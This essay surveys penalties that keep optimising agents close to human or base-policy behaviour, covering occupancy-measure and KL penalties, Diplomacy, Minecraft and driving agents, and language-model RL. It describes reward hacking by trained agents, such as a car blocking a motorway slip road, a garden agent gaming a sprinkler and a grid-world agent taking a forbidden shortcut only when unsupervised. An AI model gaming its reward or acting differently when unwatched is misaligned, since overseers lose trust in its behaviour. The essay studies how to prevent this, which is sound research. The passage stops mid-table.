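Even with a perfect model of its clerks, the printing firm could misjudge the agent if it compared their behavior one action at a time. An agent that differs from the clerks only slightly each day, but always in the same direction, can end up in situations that clerks almost never reach.

Suppose the firm can have at most 40 unpaid bills with the paper merchant. Each day, a clerk either orders paper on credit, which adds a bill, or pays one off. Clerks order on 45% of days and pay on 55%. The agent's score rewards cash in the bank, so it orders on 55% of days and pays on 45%. (A payment does nothing when no bills are left, and the merchant refuses further credit at 40.)

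The KL divergence between the agent and the clerks is only 0.02 nats a day, and none of the agent's daily choices would surprise anyone. In the long run, though, the agent averages 35.5 unpaid bills, while clerks average 4.5. The agent has 30 or more unpaid bills on 89% of days, compared with about 0.2% of days for clerks. The merchant may well go out of business as a result.

### Occupancy measures

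An occupancy measure gives the share of time a policy spends in each situation, or in each pair of situation and action. For a situation *s* and an action *a*, it is

μ(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) × E[Σ γᵗ × 1(*s*ₜ = *s*, *a*ₜ = *a*)].

The sum runs over all steps *t*. The term 1(…) equals one if the agent is in *s* and takes *a* at that step, and zero otherwise. The discount factor γ, slightly below one, gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.99, for example, step 100 counts about 37% as much as step 0. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the values for all state-action pairs add up to one.

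In the example, the agent's occupancy measure over unpaid bills is the mirror image of the clerks'. Clerks spend most of their time near zero unpaid bills, while the agent spends most of its time near 40.

An agent's average reward is the sum of the rewards for all state-action pairs, each weighted by the share of time the agent spends in that state taking that action. These shares make up the agent's occupancy measure, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same average reward under any reward function.

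### A guarantee based on situations

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes penalising an agent for differences from the base policy in its occupancy measure rather than its action probabilities. It assumes that the proxy reward correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy visits. Average speed, for example, is a reasonable proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. In the paper's traffic simulation, an agent trained only on speed stops its car on a motorway slip road. Traffic on the motorway then flows faster, but the cars behind the agent wait forever.

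Their Theorem 5.1 states that

[*J*(π, *R*) − *J*(π₀, *R*)] / σ ≥ (1/*r*) × {[*J*(π, *R̃*) − *J*(π₀, *R̃*)] / σ̃ − √[(1 − *r*²) χ²]}.

π is the agent's policy, π₀ is the base policy, *R* is the true reward and *R̃* is the proxy. *J* is the average reward a policy earns, so the left side is the agent's true improvement over the base policy. Under the base policy, the true and proxy rewards have standard deviations σ and σ̃ and correlation *r*, which must be above zero. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of μ_π(*s*, *a*)/μ_π₀(*s*, *a*) − 1 over the pairs the agent visits. The theorem applies only if the base policy also visits every pair the agent visits.

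The proof rescales the true reward and the proxy to have mean zero and standard deviation one under the base policy, giving *Z* and *Z̃* respectively. The difference *Z̃* − *rZ* has variance 1 − *r*². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching from the base policy's visits to the agent's can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The average of *Z̃* − *rZ* under the agent is therefore at most √[(1 − *r*²) χ²], and rearranging gives the theorem.

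Suppose the firm uses the number of unpaid bills as its proxy, and that under the clerks this number has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward, which is what the firm really wants. The agent that orders on 55% of days raises the proxy by 6.3 standard deviations, but its χ² is about 1,230, so the theorem guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than about 18 standard deviations. An agent that orders on 46% of days raises the proxy by 0.24 standard deviations, with a χ² of 0.06, and the theorem guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.12 standard deviations.

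Designers can't observe the true reward, but they can train the agent to maximise *J*(π, *R̃*) − λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − *r*²). Copying the base policy makes the theorem's lower bound zero, so an agent that maximises this score can't do worse than the base policy on the true reward, though it may not do better. Laidlaw and colleagues construct worlds where some policy beats the base policy on both the true and proxy rewards, but no policy brings the lower bound above zero.

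### Chi-squared and KL penalties

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio between the two occupancy measures, while KL divergence averages its logarithm. This makes a large difference for situations the base policy rarely reaches. If an agent spends 1% of its steps in a situation where the base policy spends one step in a million, the ratio is 10,000, which adds about 0.09 nats to the KL divergence but 100 to the chi-squared divergence.

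The same applies to whole plans. An agent with a KL limit of 4.6 nats can pay all 50 invoices late in 4% of runs, but its chi-squared divergence would then be over 10⁴⁷. A chi-squared limit is therefore closer to a quantilizer's limit, which caps the largest probability ratio and so also keeps the chi-squared divergence below 1/*q*.

### Why a penalty on actions gives no such guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove, in Theorem A.5, that almost no action-level penalty can guarantee that the true reward stays at or above the base policy's. The theorem covers penalties based on KL, chi-squared or any other measure in the broad family of *f*-divergences, averaged over the agent's steps and scaled by any strictly increasing function that is zero at zero. For each such penalty, there is a world where some policy has a higher penalised score than the base policy but a lower true reward.

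The proof uses a world with four situations. The proxy and the true reward are both +1 in the first and both −1 in the second. In the third, the true reward is +1 and the proxy is −1. In the fourth, the true reward is −1 and the proxy is +1. The agent can move from the third situation to the fourth but never back.

Suppose the correlation is 0.5, γ = 0.99, and the base policy makes this move with probability 1% at each step. The base policy then spends 12.5% of its time in each of the third and fourth situations and averages zero on both rewards. An agent that makes the move with probability 2% spends 8.3% of its time in the third situation and 16.7% in the fourth. Its proxy reward rises by 0.083 and its true reward falls by the same amount, but its average divergence from the base policy is only about 0.0003 nats per step.

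In a world ten times slower, the probabilities would be 0.1% and 0.2%, with γ = 0.999. The divergence would be about ten times smaller, while the change in reward would stay almost the same. Any penalty the designers fix in advance will be too weak in a slow enough world. However, the theorem doesn't show that action-level penalties always fail, and they work well in some experiments.

### Tests in four simulations

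Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and a small tomato garden. The traffic agent controls some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The pandemic agent sets the level of lockdown, and its proxy reward omits the political consequences. The diabetes agent gives a simulated patient insulin, and its proxy reward puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. The tomato agent earns extra proxy reward for standing at a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

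The researchers trained each agent with five random seeds (starting points for the random choices in training) and tried a range of penalty strengths. The table gives the median true reward at the strength that worked best for each type of penalty. Higher rewards are better, so negative rewards are better when they are closer to zero.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
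|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Best action-level penalty | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Best chi-squared occupancy penalty | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward, for comparison | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The two kinds of penalty differ most in glucose control. At every strength tested, the action-level penalty left the patient worse off than the base policy did, slightly at the best strength and far more at the weakest ones. An agent could stay close to the base policy's doses by usually giving slightly less insulin, but the patient's glucose would drift far outside the healthy range. The occupancy penalty directly discouraged this drift, and the agent trained with it did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward.

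KL occupancy penalties also beat the action-level penalties in all four simulations. They did slightly better than chi-squared in the pandemic simulation, at −10.24, and worse in the other three.

The base policies were only partly based on human behavior. The traffic policy imitated a standard model of human driving, and the pandemic policy imitated a mixture of real government strategies and hand-designed ones. The glucose policy imitated an automatic controller that adjusts insulin by a fixed formula. For the tomatoes, the researchers trained a policy on the true reward and then made it act at random 10% of the time.

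The evidence for human-like agents therefore comes mainly from traffic, where occupancy penalties had a modest advantage. The action-level penalty achieved nearly nine-tenths of the occupancy penalty's improvement. The glucose result shows that similar actions can lead to very different situations, but it provides little evidence of how often this would happen to an agent kept close to human behavior.

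### Single replies and long jobs

Action-level penalties are better suited to chatbots. When a company trains a chatbot on single replies, the prompts come from a fixed collection and the chatbot can't influence which one it gets next. Two chatbots can therefore differ only in their replies, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two kinds of penalty are then equal. For KL divergence, this holds even if each token counts as a separate action, provided the penalty adds up over the whole reply. This is because the situation is then the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text.

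Chi-squared and KL penalties can still give different results for a chatbot. At its best strength, each penalty raised the median score from 16.37, to 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL. But one of the five KL runs went badly wrong, and its chatbot beat the base model in only 12% of comparisons judged by another language model. The chatbot from the worst chi-squared run won 52% of its comparisons.

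An agent that acts over many turns influences the situations it meets later. Its emails change what merchants write back, and its payments change how many bills are unpaid. Many sequences of actions can also lead to the same situation, such as 30 unpaid bills. An occupancy penalty compares how often the two policies have 30 unpaid bills, while an action-level penalty compares their actions along the way. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to diverge as companies train language models on long conversations and tool use.

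How much situations can differ when actions are similar depends on how designers add up the divergence and describe the situation. The agent's 0.02 nats a day come to 5 nats over 250 working days, so a KL budget of one nat for the year would sharply limit its drift towards 40 unpaid bills. Such a budget also counts unusual choices that leave the firm in normal situations, whereas an occupancy penalty on situations ignores them. If the situation's description included the entire history, the KL totals for actions and situations would be equal again, because the merchants' replies cancel out of the comparison.

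### Order and history

An occupancy measure doesn't reflect the order of events unless the description of each situation includes its history. Suppose clerks pay each invoice late with probability 0.1, and the firm describes every situation only as "an invoice has arrived". An agent pays 450 invoices on time and then 50 in a row late. If every step counts equally, it has paid 10% of invoices late, as clerks do, so its occupancy penalty is zero. But the probability that a clerk would pay those last 50 invoices late is 10⁻⁵⁰.

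The firm could add the number of consecutive late payments to the description of each situation. The agent would then visit situations that clerks almost never reach, and the penalty would be enormous. However, the more history the description contains, the less often anyone visits the same situation twice, so records of clerks' work give less information about how often clerks visit each one.

### Estimating where the agent goes

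Most tasks have too many situations to count visits to each, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the agent's visits from the base policy's. If the agent visits a situation-action pair nine times as often as the base policy does, a good classifier trained on equal numbers of visits from each will give odds of nine to one that a visit to that pair came from the agent. These odds estimate the ratio used in the penalty. The method alternates between training the classifier and training the agent, whose reward falls as the ratio rises.

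*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) found that the original method didn't train its classifier enough. In traffic, the agent spent about 0.04% of its time in pairs that the base policy apparently never visited, where the theorem doesn't apply. More thorough training roughly halved this share but increased training time from about 5 hours to 10 in traffic and from 7 to 37 in glucose control. The classifier flagged no unvisited pairs in glucose control or the pandemic, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have failed to recognise them.

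A rerun of the original method again beat the base policy by a wide margin in traffic, glucose control and the tomato garden. In the pandemic it scored −12.84, below the base policy's −12.01. A better estimate of the divergence evidently doesn't always produce a better policy. Training the classifier more thoroughly raised the pandemic result to −11.06 but lowered the results in traffic and the tomato garden, although both stayed above the base policy.

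The strength of the penalty also matters. In Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose experiments, the chi-squared penalty on situation-action pairs beat the base policy over a fivefold range of strengths. The agent scored −93.3 at half the weakest of these strengths and −113.3 at double the strongest, both worse than the base policy's −72.6. In theory, a very strong penalty should make the agent copy the base policy, so the −113.3 score suggests a problem with the estimates or the training.

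Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength by looking at the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that designers can't do this in practice. The theorem gives a formula for the strength, but using it requires an estimate of the correlation. When Liu and colleagues applied the formula in the tomato garden with assumed correlations from 0.1 to 0.8, every strength gave a true reward below 1, compared with about 6 for the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues had reported rewards of about 8 or more at similar strengths, so the result seems to depend heavily on details of the training.

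### When no penalty strength works

Sometimes no penalty strength can both block an exploit and allow the improvement the designers want. Suppose a safe base policy earns a proxy reward of 1, a better policy earns 5 at a divergence of 2 from the base policy, and an exploit earns 20 at a divergence of 4. The better policy scores above the base policy only if the penalty per unit of divergence is below 2, but above the exploit only if the penalty is above 7.5.

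Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for this problem in four small grid worlds:

- In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom pays a false bonus.
- In Absent Supervisor, a forbidden shortcut costs the agent reward only when a supervisor is present.
- In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato.
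- In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should collect diamonds, but a switch makes rocks pay more.

The researchers trained a safe policy in a version of each world without the exploit, an exploiting policy on the proxy reward, and a good policy on the true reward. They checked whether any strength of occupancy penalty would rank the good policy above both of the others. They turned the learned values into actions in two ways. "Graded" policies choose higher-valued actions more often, while "near-greedy" policies choose the highest-valued action except in 5% of choices, which are random. The table shows the share of ten seeds in which a suitable penalty strength existed.

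| Policies and penalty | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded, square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Graded, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Near-greedy, square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Near-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, no strength worked in any seed. Where a strength did work, it could differ from seed to seed, so a designer might not find one setting that worked in every seed.

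The test is demanding because it compares only three fixed policies. An agent trained with the penalty might find a fourth policy that is better than the safe one but worse than the good one, and designers might be satisfied with that. The safe policies were also programs, not models of people.

The choice of base policy may explain why occupancy penalties did so much better in Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato garden. Their base policy was a good policy with some random actions added, so the agent could improve a lot by removing those mistakes. Opryshko and colleagues started from policies that had learned in a different version of the world. A penalty for leaving familiar situations is most useful when the agent can make the improvements the designers want within those situations, but it hinders improvements that require new ones.

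Opryshko and colleagues propose checking each surprising new experience before the agent learns from it, instead of holding the agent close to a base policy. Their method predicts how the agent would behave if it learned from the experience and if it didn't, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the agent's expected score under its current values. This prevented the exploits in all four grid worlds and in three simulated robot tasks, with results close to those from training on the true reward. But the agent has to start from examples without exploits, and the check won't stop an exploit that the agent's current values already favour.

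## Games and language models optimised to stay close to human behaviour

Researchers have also trained strong agents to stay close to human behaviour in board games, Minecraft and simulated traffic. Most wanted agents that would play or cooperate better, so they seldom looked for hidden harms. But their agents optimise hard while each action is pulled towards what a person would do, which is roughly what the printing firm has in mind.

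### A price on unusual actions

Many of these agents follow versions of one rule. Suppose a person takes action *a* with probability τ(*a*), and the agent expects the result *Q*(*a*) from it. The agent then takes *a* with probability

π(*a*) = τ(*a*) × exp[*Q*(*a*)/λ] / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy maximises E[*Q*] − λ × KL(π‖τ), so λ does the same job as β in the training of language models. The proof is short. Solving the rule for *Q* and substituting shows that any policy ρ scores λ ln *Z* − λ × KL(ρ‖π). KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when ρ equals π, so no other policy scores as high.

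Suppose that at some point in a game, 90% of people play a natural move that wins 50% of the time, and 10% find a better move that wins 60% of the time. The table shows how often the agent plays the better move.

| λ | exp(0.1/λ) | Agent plays the better move |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 99.96% |

λ is the price of one nat of divergence, in units of expected result. It doesn't cap the total. If a game contains 50 such choices and λ is 0.05, the agent plays the better move about 23 times, while a person plays it about five times. A person would play it 22 times or more in roughly one game in two billion. The agent's total divergence is 20 nats, and in a game twice as long it would be 40.

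Some agents reverse the penalty and use KL(τ‖π), which no longer rules out moves that people never play. Suppose that half the time an agent makes a move no person would ever make, and otherwise it plays as people do. Its KL(π‖τ) is infinite, but its KL(τ‖π) is only 0.69 nats. The reversed penalty is large mainly when an agent gives up human moves, and it can stay small even when the agent often plays inhuman ones.

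### Looking ahead in chess, Go and Diplomacy

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) started with models that predict human moves without searching ahead. For chess they used Maia, a family of models that imitate players of different strengths on the website Lichess. For Go they trained a model on about 73,000 professional games. They then added a search, which explores possible continuations and favours moves that people often play or that have led to good positions so far. This kind of search behaves approximately as if it had the reversed penalty.

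A moderate amount of search made the programs both stronger and better at predicting people. The Maia model for players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves without search and 54.3% with it. The Go model improved from 57.8% to 58.5%. At some settings, the program with search beat the one without it in more than 90% of games and still predicted people better. Good players look ahead, and a model that doesn't search misses this, so a little optimisation can make it imitate them more accurately. When the search was too weakly constrained to stay close to human moves, accuracy fell below that of the model without search.

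These figures measure human-likeness one move at a time, in positions from games between people. They can't show whether the program's own games would look human from start to finish.

Diplomacy is a harder test because it involves cooperation. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. Jacob and colleagues used a version without messages, in which players signal their intentions only through their orders. Their agent considered up to 30 likely actions for each player, looked one turn ahead and followed a form of the rule above.

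A mild pull towards human play improved the agent's results in this game. With the strength of the pull, λ, set to 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% better than a search with no pull towards human play and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately.

Jacob and colleagues also proved that, in the long run, the agent's divergence from the human model on any turn is at most the largest possible reward divided by λ. Scores in Diplomacy run from 0 to 1, so the limit is 10 nats a turn at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at λ = 0.001. The real divergence may be far smaller, but a limit of 1,000 nats rules out almost nothing. In Diplomacy, too, they measured human-likeness by single orders.

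### Diplodocus plays against people

Diplodocus, a Diplomacy program from Meta's AI laboratory, used the pull towards human play during training as well, when it learned by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a tournament of 200 games in which two versions of Diplodocus played with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was.

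With seven players, an equal share of the points would be about 14%. The two versions averaged 27% and 26% and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA, a program that learned by self-play without human games, averaged 13% and came 32nd. Its method had produced superhuman play in two-player Diplomacy, where a program doesn't need allies, but in the seven-player game a program that hasn't learned how people play cooperates poorly with them.

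A third program, BRBot, had learned to play as well as possible against imitators, with nothing keeping its own moves close to human play, and it averaged 23%. The margins of error were about four percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament doesn't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot or show that Diplodocus beats the best people. The gap was much clearer against a pool of other programs, where Diplodocus averaged 28% to 29% and BRBot averaged 18%.

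Even Diplodocus was under little pressure to choose human-like actions in the tournament. After the first turn, it chose its own actions with λ = 0.0001. At that setting, an action that is 10,000 times rarer among people than another is equally likely to be chosen if its expected score is a tenth of a percentage point higher. When the program predicted the other players' actions, it allowed for values of λ up to 0.1, which favour human-like actions much more strongly. Much of its advantage therefore probably came from predicting how people play, and from training against simulated opponents that played somewhat like people.

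Bakhtin and colleagues measured how often the programs' top-ranked orders matched those in about 630 human games. They also asked three expert players to each judge seven whole games from each program, without telling them which program had played. All three named a version of Diplodocus the most human-like, though they disagreed about which version.

The three experts' comments describe behaviour that a count of matching orders would miss. One thought that Diplodocus-Low, the version trained with the weaker pull toward human play, reconsidered its alliances every turn, which sometimes undid its careful signals before they could help it. Another saw it make plays that were stronger than a person's but that a person would be unlikely to make. These are impressions from only a few games. Two of the experts thought Diplodocus-Low very strong, and the third thought it very weak.

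### Minecraft with a keyboard and mouse

OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) used the smallest human actions of any of these projects. Its agent played Minecraft, a video game in which players dig, build and make tools in a large open world. The agent used an ordinary keyboard and mouse and chose an action 20 times a second.

Videos of people playing Minecraft are plentiful, but they don't show which keys the players pressed. The researchers therefore recorded about 2,000 hours of play by hired players, including their key presses and mouse movements. They used these recordings to train a model to work out players' actions from video. This model labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with actions, and a second model learned to imitate the players in that video.

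The imitator learned to chop down trees and sometimes made a crafting table, an early tool. It made an average of 0.19 tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the hired players. Baker and colleagues then trained it further on videos of the early game, and after that used reinforcement learning to train it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. Making the pickaxe requires a long sequence of steps, and even proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes. The agent earned a reward for each item along the way.

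| Item | Agent, share of attempts | People, share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamonds | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

A KL penalty kept the agent's behaviour close to the imitator's during this training, so that the agent would not forget skills it needed only later. Without the penalty, the agent never got past wood, sticks and crafting tables. An agent that started from random behaviour earned almost no reward. Collecting a single log takes 60 consecutive attacks on a tree, which an agent that attacked at random half the time would manage about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

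Staying close to human behaviour therefore made the agent far more capable of long plans. This is a mixed result for a designer who wants human-like actions for safety, because the imitator also gives an optimiser useful behaviours to build on. Baker and colleagues compared how often people and the agent obtained each item, but did not measure how closely its key presses or whole games resembled a person's. The agent did develop some sophisticated habits, such as burning its old wooden pickaxes as fuel once it moved on to iron.

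### Driving among people

Drivers rely on conventions that a reward may not include. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated cars with a reward only for reaching a destination, not for keeping a comfortable distance or obeying the rules of the road. A car that crashed or left the road disappeared from the scene and could no longer earn the reward.

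The researchers trained an imitator on 30 minutes of recorded human driving, then used it with the reversed penalty to pull the reward-seeking cars towards human behaviour. They trained on 200 short traffic scenes and tested on 10,000 new ones. In one test the same program drove every car, and in the other it drove one car while the rest repeated the recorded human driving.

| Agent | Reached goal, all cars | Collided, all cars | Reached goal, recorded traffic | Collided, recorded traffic |
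|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 49.2% | 14.1% | 44.0% | 14.4% |
| Reward only | 85.7% | 8.9% | 67.4% | 27.3% |
| Reward and human pull | 86.7% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 14.7% |

The cars trained only for reward did well among copies of themselves, but in recorded human traffic they collided in 27% of cases. Training them to stay close to human behaviour as well nearly halved this rate, but they then left the road somewhat more often in recorded traffic, 9.3% of the time against 7.0%. The recorded cars couldn't brake or swerve to avoid the trained cars, so there might have been fewer collisions in real traffic.

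Cornelisse and Vinitsky measured human-likeness at each step, by comparing steering and acceleration, and over the whole run, by measuring how far the car's path strayed from the human driver's path. On the training scenes, a per-step penalty for departing from human behaviour reduced the average distance between the two paths from 1.32 to 0.54, and the share of cars that reached their goals fell by only about one percentage point. This is good evidence that a per-step penalty can keep a whole plan human-like, but the plan lasted eight seconds and the agent was given the driver's final position.

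### Could the language model already do it?

The most detailed studies of small changes that add up come from language models. Companies often reward a base model for solving problems with checkable answers. (AlphaStar had a comparable start, since it first learned from human games and paid a penalty for drifting away from them.)

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training teaches new reasoning or makes existing reasoning more frequent. They let each model attempt a problem *k* times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion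 parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

Repeated attempts make a large difference when success is rare. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 92% chance (1 − 0.98¹²⁸) of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Raising its success rate from 2% to 80% through training requires a divergence of only 2.6 nats over the whole answer, or an average of 0.0026 nats per token for a 1,000-token answer.

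A correct answer can also come from bad reasoning and luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest problems the models had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was properly reasoned. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems.

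Whether a model is "already able" to solve a problem depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Yue and colleagues point out that random typing would eventually produce any solution, so the number of attempts has to be realistic. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes their conclusion, arguing that training can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. The experiments by Yue and colleagues used fairly small models and don't settle what much longer training does to the strongest ones. The observation about rare successes still holds for some newer base models. The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that two of them could solve difficult problems without worked examples, even when successful attempts were infrequent.

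If Yue and colleagues are right, a trained model does little that its base model would never do. That doesn't rule out harmful plans, since a few clerks also followed the printing firm's ruinous plan. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty also didn't preserve the base model's variety. A model trained with a light penalty succeeded on the first attempt about as often as one trained without it, but solved far fewer problems when given 128 attempts.

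### A few tokens that change the answer

When a reasoning model writes out a solution, much of the text is nearly determined by what came before. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens from such a model. Entropy is high when many next tokens are plausible and zero when only one is possible. More than half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, roughly that of a choice between two words where one has a 99.9% probability. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.67 nats, about that of a 60–40 choice.

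The most uncertain tokens were often words that set the direction of an argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "because". The most certain ones mostly completed a word, a formula or a piece of code. Wang and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning on only the most uncertain fifth of tokens. Compared with training on every token, the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, did about as well, and the largest, with 32 billion, scored 11 points higher on the 2025 edition of AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest. Training on only the other four-fifths made results markedly worse.

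Training also changed little about where the model was uncertain. When the 14-billion-parameter model finished training, the fifth of positions where it was most uncertain overlapped with the base model's by more than 86%.

*Sparse but Critical* uses token swaps to count how many such choices it takes to change a result. The table shows the counts for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 under two training methods, SimpleRL and DAPO, with swaps only where the two versions disagreed substantially.

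| Tokens swapped in | Average number per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL's, into base model's answers | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base model's, into SimpleRL's answers | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO's, into base model's answers | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| Base model's, into DAPO's answers | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

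On the 2025 contest, swapping in an average of 13 tokens from SimpleRL raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above the trained model's own score. The small number of swaps is surprising, although swapping the tokens on which two models disagree would be expected to make one perform like the other.

A filter on single tokens would stop little of this. Even where the two models differed most, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. The base model's tokens that ruined the trained model's answers were also mostly sensible words. Readers might see little difference between two continuations of a sentence, even though the model is much more likely to reach the right answer after one than the other.

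The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how hard a model has optimised. When the same team trained the base model to imitate worked solutions, far more token positions changed than under reinforcement learning. A model trained to imitate may write in a different style from the base model throughout, while one trained to optimise may keep the style and change a few decisions.

### Sharpening each token or the whole text

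Language models can also improve without a reward if they produce their more probable texts more often. This can be done by "sharpening" the distribution, which means raising every probability to a power α above one and rescaling the results to add up to one. Sharpening the base model's distribution *p* over whole texts follows the rule from the start of this section, with the score *Q* = ln *p* and λ = 1/(α − 1).

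Developers often sharpen each token's distribution, a method called low-temperature sampling. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, show that this differs from sharpening the distribution over whole texts. The table shows their example of two-letter texts, with α = 2 and the original probabilities rescaled to add up to one.

| Text | Original | Each token sharpened | Whole text sharpened |
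|---|---|---|---|
| *ab* | 44.4% | 39.0% | 56.1% |
| *ba* | 27.8% | 30.5% | 21.9% |
| *bb* | 27.8% | 30.5% | 21.9% |

The first letter is more likely to be *b*, because two texts begin with it. Sharpening each token favours *b*, so *ab*, the most likely text, becomes less common than before. Sharpening the whole text takes into account what can follow each first letter and makes *ab* more common. The same power applied to the same base model can therefore make a text more or less common, depending on whether it applies to each token or to the whole text.

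Sharpening whole texts exactly would require adding up the probabilities of every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes a passage, then rewrites everything after a random point in it. A formula based on the two versions' probabilities determines which one to keep. After several rounds, the model extends the passage and repeats the process. With α = 4, this took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary writing.

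The table compares the methods on one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reinforcement learning in the last row used mathematics problems only.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Each token sharpened | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Whole text sharpened | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

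Whole-text sharpening came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and did better in programming, without using a reward or extra training. Sharpening each token gave most of the improvement, so the difference between the two sharpening methods was moderate here. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) later combined the two lines of research by using entropy to guide whole-text sharpening.

Sharpening makes common behaviour more common, so whether it does harm depends on which habits are common. If clerks pay one invoice in ten late, a copy of them sharpened with α = 4 would pay all 50 on time in 99% of runs, compared with 0.5% for the clerks themselves. No clerk is that reliable, and the merchant would benefit. But if 60% of clerks skipped the check on each delivery, the sharpened copy would skip it 84% of the time. In both cases, the copy's plans would be much less varied than people's.

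### Closeness to people or to a model of them

In the Diplomacy and driving studies, staying close to human behaviour helped because other people were part of the task and a good plan had to fit their expectations. The driving agents also recovered some of what their reward had left out. This result gives some support to the hope that a pull towards human behaviour will supply unstated rules.

The language-model studies, by contrast, show that an agent can choose nearly every token as before and still reach very different results. In mathematics the designers wanted this change, because the reward was for correct answers. The Mixtral teacher that learned to stay silent suggests that the same mechanism would work equally well for a flawed reward. We can't tell from the number of changed tokens whether the new results are better or worse for anyone.

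The two bodies of evidence also differ in what "human" means. The game and driving researchers trained their models directly on people's moves. A base language model learns from web pages, books, code and, increasingly, text written by other models. Much of the human-written text is edited work, which leaves out most of the attempts and actions that led to the published version. A base model therefore approximates a person doing the job even less closely than a model trained on clerks' records would.

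*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared 46 people with a range of models in an information-gathering game in which an ideal player would succeed 68% of the time. The people fell short of this by 1.5 percentage points on average, and the models in one comparison by 5.4 to 10.8 points. The larger version of Centaur, a model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, fell short by 7.4 points. Most of the other models had received further training to follow instructions, so the comparison is better evidence about language models in general than about base models.

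## At which level to require human-likeness

The experiments with games and language models mostly measured human-likeness in whatever unit the data was recorded in, such as a chess move or a token. A designer who wants human-like behaviour for safety has to choose the unit more carefully. The printing firm could require its agent to resemble a clerk in every keystroke, in every message or purchase, in every subtask (such as finding a new supplier), or in the year's purchasing as a whole.

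Suppose the firm has complete records of ten clerks for five years. The table compares the four levels, with invented but plausible numbers of examples.

| Unit | What the rule excludes | Human examples | What the agent can still combine |
|---|---|---|---|
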